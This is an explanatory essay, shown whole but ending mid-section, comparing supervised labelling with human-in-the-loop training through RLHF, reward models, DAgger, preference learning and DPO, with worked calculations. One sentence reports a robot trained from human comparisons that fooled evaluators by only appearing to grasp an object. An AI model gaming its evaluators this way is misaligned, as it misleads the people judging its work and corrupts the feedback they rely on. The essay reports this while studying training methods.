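# Human-in-the-loop training compared with supervised labelling

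## Labels collected in advance, feedback on outputs, and the meaning of prior knowledge

Machine learning fits a computer program, called the model, to examples so that it can handle new cases. Many of these examples require human work, such as marking which scans show a tumour or writing translations for a program to imitate. In supervised labelling, people attach correct answers to a set of examples before training, and the model learns to reproduce them. In human-in-the-loop training, people respond to the model's outputs or questions during training, and their responses shape the next round. For example, a radiologist doing supervised labelling might label ten thousand scans before training and have no further role. If the radiologist also reviewed the latest model's readings each week and corrected the bad ones before the next training run, that would be human-in-the-loop training.

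*Closing the AI-Loop* (Stübinger and Grosch, 2026) describes supervised learning as a sequence of collecting labelled data, training the model and putting it to use. It describes human-in-the-loop training as a cycle in which people check the model's results and their corrections go into retraining. Most projects start with labelled data and go through the cycle afterwards, so the useful comparison is between two stages of one project.

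### One task, done both ways

Summarising is a good example because it has no single right answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained language models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far, and writes by choosing one word after another. These models had already gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from books and web pages.

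The labels came from Reddit users, who often add a short summary to a long post under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). From about 3 million posts, the team kept 123,169 that passed its quality filters and had summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It held back about 5% for checking and used the rest to train the model to assign a higher probability to the poster's summary, given the post. The posters weren't writing for a model and never saw a model's output.

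A known weakness of this kind of training is that its objective cannot treat an invented fact as worse than a harmless synonym, because both depart from the poster's wording. The objective also rewards the model for imitating the bad summaries in the collection along with the good ones.

For the paper "Learning to summarize from human feedback", researchers hired labellers, showed them two summaries of the same post, and asked which was better. The summaries came from the current model, older models or the people who wrote the posts. The researchers then retrained the model and sent out new batches that included the new models' summaries, collecting 64,832 comparisons in total.

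Several things changed at once between these two stages. Reddit's users had chosen the topics of the labelled examples, and about two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. In the comparison stage, the researchers chose which outputs to show people, and they admit they had no systematic plan for doing so. In active learning, the model makes that choice. The labellers also judged text instead of writing it as the posters had, and they could react to faults that a model had only just developed.

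Evaluators preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times as large. Some of this difference is due to length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries; at 6.7 billion parameters, length explains about a third of the gap between the two methods. A more serious problem is that labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, while the team lacked the resources to spend as many hours on well-written summaries for a supervised model. The experiment therefore shows that training based on comparisons beats training on summaries collected from Reddit, but it doesn't show whether an hour of judging improves a model more than an hour of careful writing.

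### Ways of giving feedback

The Reddit project used all four of the common kinds of human response, though only two of them for training.

| Kind of feedback | What the person does | In the Reddit project |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Produces a complete example of the desired behaviour | The posters' own summaries, for supervised training |
| Correction | Changes something the model has just done or written | Small improving edits to summaries, for testing |
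| Comparison | Chooses the better of two outputs | 64,832 choices, for training on feedback |
| Rating | Gives one output a score on a scale | Scores from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, for evaluation |

The 2021 survey *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* sorts feedback in a similar way, into showing, evaluating, sorting and categorising. Its running example is a warehouse robot that restocks shelves. A person can guide the arm to the right shelf, adjust its grip halfway through, rank several places for a box, or score the finished job. These differ in how much the person can express. There is no limit to the number of different demonstrations a person could give, but someone comparing two grips can only pick one of them, and if both are bad, they can't tell the robot what a good one would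 be. A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, far less than a written summary does.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), from an earlier OpenAI project, gives a practical reason for asking labellers to compare outputs instead of scoring them. People found it hard to give consistent absolute scores with fine distinctions, and in tests on artificial tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. The team had labellers pick the best of four outputs to get a more informative answer for the effort of reading each prompt.

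Feedback can also be written criticism. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, a 2022 paper, people commented on a model's summaries, the model revised the summaries using the comments, and the researchers trained it on the best revisions. After training with only 100 comments, the model produced summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time (±5 points), compared with 44% when it was trained on its unrevised summaries.

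### How RLHF turns comparisons into training

A comparison says which of two summaries is better, but a model that writes summaries needs a signal for every new one it produces. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fills that gap. It usually begins with a supervised model and then takes three steps:

1. Draw two or more outputs for the same prompt and have people choose the better one.
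2. Train a reward model on these choices, so that it can score outputs in people's place.
3. Train the policy, the rule by which the summariser chooses its next word, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

A team can then return to the first step with outputs from the improved policy. Some descriptions divide the steps differently. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lists the initial supervised training as a separate phase and includes collecting comparisons in the phase that trains the reward model.

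The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives output A the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If the reward model gives two outputs equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. If output A leads output B by 1, A's chance is 73%, and if it leads by 2, its chance is 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. With A ahead by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. The less probable a choice was under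 the model, the more it changes the scores.

The formula assumes that everybody's choices reflect a single underlying score plus some noise. That is a strong assumption for summaries. In the Reddit project, two labellers who saw the same pair agreed 72% of the time, and the formula treats their disagreements as noise whether they came from careless clicks or real differences in taste.

No people take part in the third step. Stiennon and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning for a million episodes, in each of which the reward model scored one summary. That is roughly fifteen machine scores for every human comparison. The step could use posts without a usable TL;DR, since it needed no reference summary to imitate. This training makes more use of the 64,832 human judgements but adds no new ones. New human information comes only from returning to the first step. Ziegler and colleagues did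 this during training in their online version, where labellers kept judging the changing policy's outputs and the team retrained the reward model 19 times.

Training on human comparisons does not necessarily put people in the loop. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to adjust a language model directly on a fixed collection of comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. People may have made all of those comparisons before training started. Such feedback is offline, and its timing resembles that of supervised labelling.

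Human-in-the-loop training is much older than language models that can summarise. Research on active learning goes back to the late 1980s, and Burr Settles published a book-length introduction to it in 2012. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen's 2003 paper "Interactive machine learning" described letting users train an image classifier by marking parts of a picture, looking at the result and marking some more. According to Stübinger and Grosch, the model decides what to ask in active learning, while the user decides what to fix in interactive learning. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER, from 2009, fitted a reward model to a trainer's ratings of an agent's behaviour. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues fitted one to comparisons instead, and the OpenAI projects applied the method to text. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) treats RLHF as one branch of a large family of methods for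 adapting a pretrained model.

### Three meanings of "prior knowledge"

Advocates of human-in-the-loop training often say that it gives a model the benefit of people's prior knowledge. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* that humans "have rich prior knowledge" and that a machine able to learn from it would do better where data are sparse, as in clinical diagnosis. On this view, a model need not work out from data what a person can tell it.

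The idea is plausible, but Wu and colleagues assert it without testing it. The tables in their survey list scores for individual systems before and after people stepped in. One outlier-detection method, for instance, went from finding 88% of outliers to 94%. The tables do not show what the same human effort would have achieved as ordinary labels. Wu and colleagues also concede that most current methods pass on human knowledge through annotation, which they regard as only the most basic way to do so.

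Part of the difficulty is that "prior knowledge" can mean three different things.

In everyday use, prior knowledge means what a person already knows. One post in the Reddit collection came from a dog owner whose local fleas had become resistant to every treatment except Comfortis, and who worried about its side effects. A model's summary listed Comfortis among the treatments that no longer worked. A careful reader spots the mistake at once, drawing on a lifetime of reading and perhaps some experience with dogs. But if that reader rejects the summary in a comparison, the record contains only the two texts and the choice, and the reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of other choices.

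In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probabilities assigned to hypotheses before the next data arrive. These probabilities do not have to come from a person or be correct.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Suppose that in every comparison the better summary was also the longer one. "Prefer complete summaries" and "prefer long summaries" would both fit the choices, so which rule the reward model learned would depend on something else, which might be its architecture, its pretraining or the training procedure. The Reddit reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller's edit made a summary both better and shorter, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

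Researchers use the term "prior knowledge" loosely. The survey *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) reserves it for knowledge that exists separately from the data and that developers explicitly build into the learning process, such as a rule or an equation that an expert has written down. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) uses the same definition but allows that the knowledge can also come "more informally via human feedback". A click on the better of two summaries fits the shared definition poorly because the click is data, even though the knowledge behind it existed beforehand.

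### Feedback as evidence, and the next round's prior

Strictly speaking, feedback is evidence. It becomes part of the prior only in the next round, when the posterior (the probabilities updated on that evidence) is used as the new prior.

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a team wants to know how often labellers would approve of a summariser's output. Before seeing any votes, it describes its uncertainty about the approval rate with a Beta(2,2) distribution. The Beta distribution is a standard way to express beliefs about a proportion. Its two numbers behave like running tallies for and against, and its mean is the first number divided by their sum, here 0.5. Ten votes come in, 8 approvals and 2 rejections. Updating means adding them to the tallies:

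Beta(2 + 8, 2 + 2) = Beta(10,4).

The mean is now 10/14, or about 0.71. It is below the raw 80% because the prior pulls it towards 0.5. The next round starts from Beta(10,4). If that round brings 3 approvals and 7 rejections, the distribution becomes Beta(13,11), with a mean of 0.54.

If all twenty votes had arrived together, the posterior would still have been Beta(13,11), so splitting feedback into rounds adds nothing by itself. Rounds can help when earlier answers change which questions people get next, or when the model has changed and its new outputs need judging. But a change to the model also makes the old votes weaker evidence, because they were about the previous model's outputs. A team that uses Beta(10,4) as the prior for a retrained summariser is assuming that the approval rate has not changed.

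The same calculation shows the problem with counting a model's scores as human votes. Suppose the team trains a reward model on the first ten votes, has it judge ten more summaries, and again gets 8 approvals and 2 rejections. If the team adds these to the tally as human votes, it reaches Beta(18,6). The mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls from about 0.12 to 0.09, so the team becomes more confident even though it has collected no new human votes.

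### The pretrained model as the prior in RLHF

RLHF has a Bayesian reading of its own, in which the prior is a language model. If the third step did nothing but maximise reward, the ideal policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. To prevent this, RLHF subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The policy maximises

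average reward − beta × KL(policy, reference),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and beta sets the price of moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best solution has the form of a Bayesian update:

ideal probability of an output ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / beta).

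The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward stands in for the evidence, and the ideal policy is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof that this ideal policy maximizes the objective. The objective equals a constant minus beta times the KL divergence between the policy being trained and the ideal policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the trained policy matches the ideal one.

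Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reward model scores the rarer one 2 points higher, and beta is 1. The common answer keeps its weight of 0.9, and the rarer answer gets 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 raises the rarer answer's share from 0.10 to about 0.45, so the better-scoring answer is still slightly less likely. The policy stops there because this share maximizes the objective. With the common answer's reward set at 0, the objective is 0.20 at the reference model, 0.49 at a share of 0.45, and −0.30 if the policy switches entirely to the rarer answer, because the penalty then outweighs the reward.

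Whoever runs the training chooses beta, which determines how much weight the evidence gets. At a beta of 2 the rarer answer's share would be 0.23, and at 0.5 it would be 0.86. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. At that setting a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 7.4, even though the same lead corresponds to only a 52.5% chance that a labeller would prefer it under the Bradley-Terry formula. A statistician, by contrast, would weigh evidence by how much it reveals. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary and say that it gives little guidance on settings of this kind. The formula also describes an ideal that real training only approximates.

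In the Bayesian reading, the prior limits what feedback can change. An output with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. With a beta of 1, an output that starts at a probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of nearly 14 to become as likely as one that starts near certainty. Feedback of this kind therefore mostly redistributes probability among outputs the model could already produce.

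In the Reddit project, the reference, and so the prior, was the supervised model, which had learned from the posters' summaries. The labels written in advance were therefore part of the prior, and the labellers' comparisons supplied the evidence. This is roughly the reverse of the claim that feedback provides the prior knowledge. In each later round, the team started again from a supervised model rather than the previous round's policy and trained a new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, so the human evidence accumulated in the comparison data.

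A team could instead make the new policy the next reference model, which is closer to the textbook case where a posterior becomes the next prior. This can be a real update if the team uses new comparisons, but reusing the old reward model counts the same evidence twice. In the two-answer example, reusing it raises the rarer answer's probability from 0.45 to 0.86, the same result as halving beta at the start.

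## The view that judging and correcting outputs conveys knowledge that labels miss

Researchers who put people in the loop often do so because they think a person's response to a model's own output conveys knowledge that labels written in advance leave out. They argue that people respond to the situations the model gets into, including those it reaches through its own mistakes. They also argue that people can often recognise good work that they could neither produce nor describe, and that when someone picks one option over another, the rejected option is evidence too.

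### Feedback where the model goes wrong

A driving model's steering determines what its camera shows a second later, whereas a medical model's reading of one scan has no effect on which scan comes next. Suppose a team records a careful driver for many hours and trains a model by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of actions from recorded demonstrations. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. When the model drifts towards the edge, it meets images unlike those in its training data, steers worse and drifts further, a problem researchers call compounding error.

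Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad it can get. Let ε be the rate at which the cloned policy departs from the expert's action in situations the expert would meet, let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The chance of a mistake somewhere along the way is at most Tε, and one mistake can spoil at most T steps. The policy's total cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most

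Tε × T = T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, this limit is 0.001 × 100² = 10, and doubling the task's length quadruples it. The actual loss may be lower. For example, if the first wrong action ruined that step and every later one, the expected loss would be about 4.9 steps. But in some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the length, so a team that knows only ε and T cannot guarantee a lower limit.

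The remedy that Ross and his co-authors proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the team trains a first policy on the recorded situations and actions.
2. That policy performs the task and drifts into situations of its own.
3. The expert states the right action for each of those situations.
4. The team adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
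5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the team keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take over at random moments, so that a poor policy doesn't spend its whole run in situations a better one would never reach. The expert's answers are ordinary labels and the training is ordinary supervised learning, but the learner's behaviour now determines which situations get labelled, which makes the data on-policy.

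This permits a better guarantee. Suppose a policy departs from the expert at rate ε in the situations the policy itself encounters, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then the policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. With u = 1, the limit for the same task is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the figure for cloning.

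Part of that hundredfold gap comes from the assumptions. The cloning figure allows for mistakes that ruin the rest of the task. If mistakes are that serious, u can be as large as 100, which would make the DAgger limit 10 as well. The two error rates are also measured in different situations, and a policy that errs once in a thousand steps on the expert's tidy runs may err more often on its own untidy ones. Later theoretical work has narrowed DAgger's advantage further. The guarantee also assumes that the expert's answers are correct, and people's corrections to a robot may not be.

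Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. Policies trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained almost no recoveries. DAgger used about 1,000 labelled images per round. Its policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never did after 15.

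The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's state. The program always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy cloned from it often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of getting free, and adding more of the program's runs didn't help. DAgger's policies got stuck in the same places in early rounds, but the program then labelled those situations and the policies learned to jump.

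The gain shrinks when a model's outputs have little effect on its later inputs. In a handwriting test, a program read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. It reached 83.6% accuracy when it was trained with the correct previous letter every time, and 85.5% when it was trained with DAgger. This argument for human-in-the-loop training doesn't apply to a model that classifies unrelated scans.

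This argument applies strongly to language models that work as agents, since an early mistake changes what the model reads afterwards. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fix real software bugs. A model with 4 billion parameters fixed 27.3% of the test bugs after DAgger-style training, compared with 22.9% after cloning a stronger model's successful runs. At 8 billion parameters, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%. The team also measured how far the student's word choices diverged from the teacher's on text the student had produced. With cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

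Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. The student starts the task, and an expert model takes over at a random turn and finishes it. The recorded continuation therefore begins from the state the student left, including any mistakes. When Li and colleagues tried a similar handover, the 4-billion-parameter model fixed 24.5% of the bugs.

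In both projects the teacher was another model, so no new human judgement entered training. The results support the claim that labels are more useful when they cover situations the learner gets into, whoever supplies them. They do not show how well people would do the teacher's job, which in the experiments by Li and colleagues meant giving an answer at every turn of every run.

### Recognising what one cannot produce

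DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action at every step, and some tasks have no such expert. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, moves by applying force at its joints many times a second. Few people could make it do a backflip by controlling those forces, but almost anyone can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues built a training method on this ability to "recognize" good behaviour without demonstrating it. The method was an early form of RLHF in which all three steps ran at once. People compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, while the policy's latest behaviour kept supplying new clips. To allow for mistakes, the team assumed that one answer in ten was random. It also trained three reward models side by side and usually sent people the pairs on which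 the models' predictions differed most. This form of active learning made results worse on some tasks.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight standard simulated-robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the task's true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but no progress past the first level of Qbert |
| Hopper backflip | 900, in under an hour | Repeated flips with upright landings |
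| Running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

The contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so each standard task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of play, too much for anyone to watch in full, and people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

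In two cases the comparisons seem to have conveyed knowledge that the task's reward lacked. In Enduro, the score rises when the player overtakes another car, which a beginner acting at random rarely manages. The labellers preferred clips in which the car was getting closer to overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences outperformed one that the same team trained on the score itself, using its standard method. For a task with a four-legged robot, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Training on these choices worked better than training on simulated choices based on the task's reward, even though that reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright.

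The experiments also show why the judging had to continue during training. Using simulated answers, Christiano's team tested its usual schedule against one that collected every comparison at the start. Early comparisons covered only the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent, so the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, one resulting agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

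The study provides limited evidence about people. Each result with human feedback on the standard tasks comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves judged the clips for the three new behaviours. They had no comparison group giving demonstrations for the same number of hours. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backflips, and the result looked less elegant than the flip learned from under an hour of comparisons. This comparison covers one task, and the people who designed the method judged it. The same post also describes evaluators who were misled by a robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

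The ability to judge also lets people improve a model beyond what they could demonstrate. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that demonstrating demands more of a person than giving feedback, which requires only the ability to judge outcomes. If the quality of a model's outputs follows a bell curve, a judge who always picks the better of two gets an output that is, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the model's mean. A judge who is right only 75% of the time, regardless of how far apart the two are in quality, still gains 0.28. Neither judge needs to be able to produce either output. Training on such choices can raise the mean, and further rounds can raise it again as long as the outputs still vary and the judges can still tell good from bad.

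Legal work offers a test of whether experts can recognise quality that they struggle to specify. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers assessed them. For half of the tasks, a lawyer scored each answer against a rubric that legal experts had written in advance, which listed criteria and the points for each. For the rest, the lawyer chose the better of two answers. The choices agreed with the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores, and a typical choice took 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring.

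The gap became much wider when the researchers pooled all the lawyers' answers on each task. The rank correlation with the intended order (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) then averaged 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubrics. Pooling has this effect because independent errors tend to cancel. Each pair of quality levels had about 17 votes per task, and if each voter is right two times in three, the majority is right more than nine times in ten.

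A follow-up test weakens the result considerably. The better answers were usually longer, so the team regenerated some of the weaker answers to make them the longer ones and asked lawyers to choose again. The team estimated that about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. If the same share applied to all the choices, adjusting for length would reduce their agreement with the intended order to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. Longer legal answers may be better because they cover more, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The study supports choices as a fast way for experts to rank work, but its evidence that they capture unspoken expertise is weak. The team also tested only evaluation and did not train a model on either the choices or the rubric scores.

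### What a rejected option reveals

Supervised labelling treats an answer as something to reproduce. An alternative is to ask why the person chose that answer over the others available. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) turns this question into a general method for learning what people want, treating every response as a choice that tends to favour the better option.

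The choice set, C, contains everything the person could have done. The grounding function, ψ, translates each option into behaviour by the robot or model, since a reward applies to behaviour and not to, say, a push on a robot's arm. Together they give the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c:

P(c given r) = exp(beta × r(ψ(c))) / sum over all options c′ in C of exp(beta × r(ψ(c′))).

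Here beta describes how reliably the person picks the better option, unlike the beta that sets the penalty in RLHF. When beta is 0, the person chooses at random, and as beta grows, the person becomes almost certain to choose the best option. When C contains two outputs and beta is 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

| Response | Options the person had | Behaviour that an option stands for |
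|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs on offer | The output itself |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | The demonstrated run |
| Correction by pushing a robot | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on as planned |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any run that fits the instruction |

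Pressing a robot's off switch, for example, is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do was worse than standing still, because the person could have let it carry on. A programmer might miss this by treating the switch only as a command to end the current run. Jeon et al. apply the same reasoning when nobody is giving feedback at all. If a carpet next to a paved path shows no footprints, people have probably been avoiding it.

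For example, a team might be unsure whether a person wants short answers or sourced ones, and start with even odds. An answer has a reward of 1 if it is the kind the person wants and 0 otherwise. Beta is 1, so an option with reward 1 has a weight of exp(1), or about 2.72, and an option with reward 0 has a weight of exp(0), or 1.

The person first writes an answer from scratch. Of the four possible types (short or long, with or without sources), they choose a short one with sources. Under both hypotheses, this type and one other have a reward of 1, so its probability is 2.72 / (2.72 + 2.72 + 1 + 1) = 0.37 and the odds stay even. The answer is just what the person wanted, but it doesn't show which feature mattered.

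Now the team shows the person a long sourced answer and a short unsourced one, and the person picks the long one. Someone who wants sources would pick it with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73, and someone who wants brevity with probability 1 / 3.72 = 0.27. Since the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, knowing that the person turned down the short answer raises the probability that they want sources from 0.5 to 0.73.

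The comparison was informative because it made the person choose between the two wishes. If the team had offered a short sourced answer against a long unsourced one, both kinds of person would have favoured the same option and the odds would have stayed even. If the person had written a long sourced answer at first, that demonstration alone would have moved the probability to 0.73. The loop lets a team choose the next question based on what is still uncertain. A team could write equally good questions before training only if it already knew which possibilities it would need to distinguish.

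The method also depends on identifying the right choice set. Suppose the person who wrote the short sourced answer had no time for a long one. The real options were then two short answers, one with sources and one without. Someone who only cared about brevity would have picked each with probability 0.5, while someone who wanted sources would have picked the sourced one with probability 0.73. The same answer now raises the probability of "sourced" from 0.5 to only 0.59. Jeon and her co-authors acknowledge this risk, which arises because the team has to guess what a demonstrator could have done instead. In a comparison, the team knows the options because it supplied them.

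### How much one answer can carry

A comparison can convey at most one bit, which counts against this view. It conveys less when the answer is doubtful, and the choice in the example above supplied only about 0.16 bits about what the person wanted. A demonstration can convey more. If a perfectly reliable person wanted exactly one of the four types of answer, a single written example would identify the type, while a team using comparisons would need at least two.

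Demonstrations can also arrive quickly. The kart player in the DAgger experiment supplied about 1,000 steering values per lap, at five a second for a little over three minutes. In that time, one of Christiano's contractors would have made between 40 and 67 comparisons. Most steering values closely resemble the ones just before them, so the difference in information is much smaller than these counts suggest, but the demonstrator can still provide more.

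*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined this trade-off in small grid worlds by measuring how many possible reward functions remained consistent with the feedback. Five demonstrations ruled out more reward functions than five answers of any other kind. A demonstration implies that the chosen route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point, while a comparison covers only one pair.

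With unlimited feedback the order reversed, and comparisons ruled out the most possibilities. Even endless demonstrations of the best route cannot show which of two bad routes is worse, but a comparison can. Larian's team proves this advantage for a teacher who never makes a mistake, so the result doesn't establish how much busy people's comparisons would reveal in practice. The choice of pairs mattered here too. In a world with pools of lava, randomly drawn pairs of routes seldom differed in whether they touched the lava, so random comparisons taught the learner less than emergency stops, which people would make just before the robot went in.

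These findings suggest using demonstrations first and comparisons later. Jeon and colleagues found the same order when a simulated learner could request whichever kind of feedback had the highest expected information. Demonstrations were best while the reward was still very uncertain, and comparisons for the final adjustments. Ibarz and colleagues had already used this combination on Atari, where it let agents learn games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and hard to find. RLHF for language models usually follows the same order.

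Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of feedback types as training signals in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They used ten simulated tasks: six with walking, running or swimming bodies, one with a robot arm and three with cars in traffic. For each of six feedback types, they trained a reward model on 10,000 items and then trained agents to maximise its scores. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that each assigned a value to a group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such groups.

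The two types of feedback based on descriptions generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best on the swimming task. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks, which counts against assuming that comparisons are the natural choice. When Metz's team added errors, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those trained on descriptions.

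However, none of the feedback came from people. A program generated it from the tasks' true rewards and from expert policies, which removes most of the practical reasons for preferring one type over another. The program could rate behaviour from 1 to 10 with perfect consistency, which people find hard. Its descriptions were averages of the true reward, which no person could supply for 10,000 groups, and Metz and colleagues concede that real descriptions would be difficult to collect. The team also measured feedback in items rather than hours, so a demonstration counted the same as a click. They gathered all the feedback before training the reward models, so the results show which types of feedback can be useful but not when to ask for it.

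Reward models trained on demonstrations agreed poorly with the true reward, yet on a task with a simulated humanoid they produced agents nearly as good as the experts. This finding should carry over to human feedback, so a team can't rank types of feedback by how accurately the reward models score behaviour; it has to train agents and see how they perform. Combining all six types of feedback didn't reliably help. On one running task the combination matched the best single type, but on a walking task it did no better than the average of the six.

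## The view that a fixed dataset is enough

Several theorists argue that a fixed collection of comparisons or demonstrations can contain most of what a model needs from people. The case for asking people again during training depends on later answers adding something that earlier ones left out, and these theorists question how often that happens. They also argue that some of the gains credited to human-in-the-loop training come from making better use of old data.

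### Scoring new outputs adds no human information

Information theory limits what a team can get out of judgements it already has. Let X be what people want, Y the comparisons they made, and Z anything computed from those comparisons, such as a reward model or its scores. The data processing inequality is

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can lose information about X but cannot add any. In the earlier example, a person's choice of a long answer with sources carried about 0.16 bits about whether they cared more for sources or for brevity. If a reward model trained on that choice alone scored a million new answers, the million scores would still carry at most 0.16 bits about the person's wish.

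A reward model cannot add information to the data it is trained on, so it is unclear why RLHF should train one before training the policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy without a separate reward model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that both methods reach the same policy under two ideal conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to represent exactly the same set of scoring rules, and training must always find the exact optimum.

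The proof relies on the fact that a language model can double as a scorer. Adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each word of an output produces a score for that output. Leaving the reference model aside for the moment, the argument has three steps:

1. Direct training looks for the policy whose scores make people's choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. Reward-model training looks for the scores that make the same choices most probable. Both search the same set of scoring rules, so the best reward for each output equals the logarithm of its probability under the best policy.
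2. Reinforcement learning then maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy's outputs varied. The best solution gives each output a probability proportional to exp(reward).
3. Taking the exponential of a logarithm gives back the original number, so the reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct training had already found.

Suppose people compare outputs A and B ten times and choose A eight times. Direct training gives A a probability of 0.8, because odds of 4 to 1 fit the choices best. The reward model scores A higher than B by ln 4, or about 1.39. Reinforcement learning turns that difference back into odds of exp(ln 4) = 4, so A again gets a probability of 0.8.

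A second theorem covers the usual case with a reference model, if the policy can represent the ideal solution. If the reference gives A a probability of 0.1, its odds are 1 to 9. Both RLHF and DPO multiply those odds by 4, which gives A a probability of about 0.31.

The team proved a related result for demonstrations. In a method called SPIN, the model writes its own answer to each prompt, and training treats the human answer as the winner and the model's answer as the loser. In the simplest version, the model's own answers have no effect on average, because its probabilities always add up to 1 and the updates from its various answers cancel out. This leaves ordinary supervised training on the human answers.

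### An experiment that contradicts the theorem

Swamy's team tested the theory on the Reddit summarising task with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They kept the two routes as similar as they could. Both started from the same supervised model, used the same human comparisons, and adjusted the policy using DPO with the same settings. The reward model also started from that supervised model, with one extra layer to produce a score.

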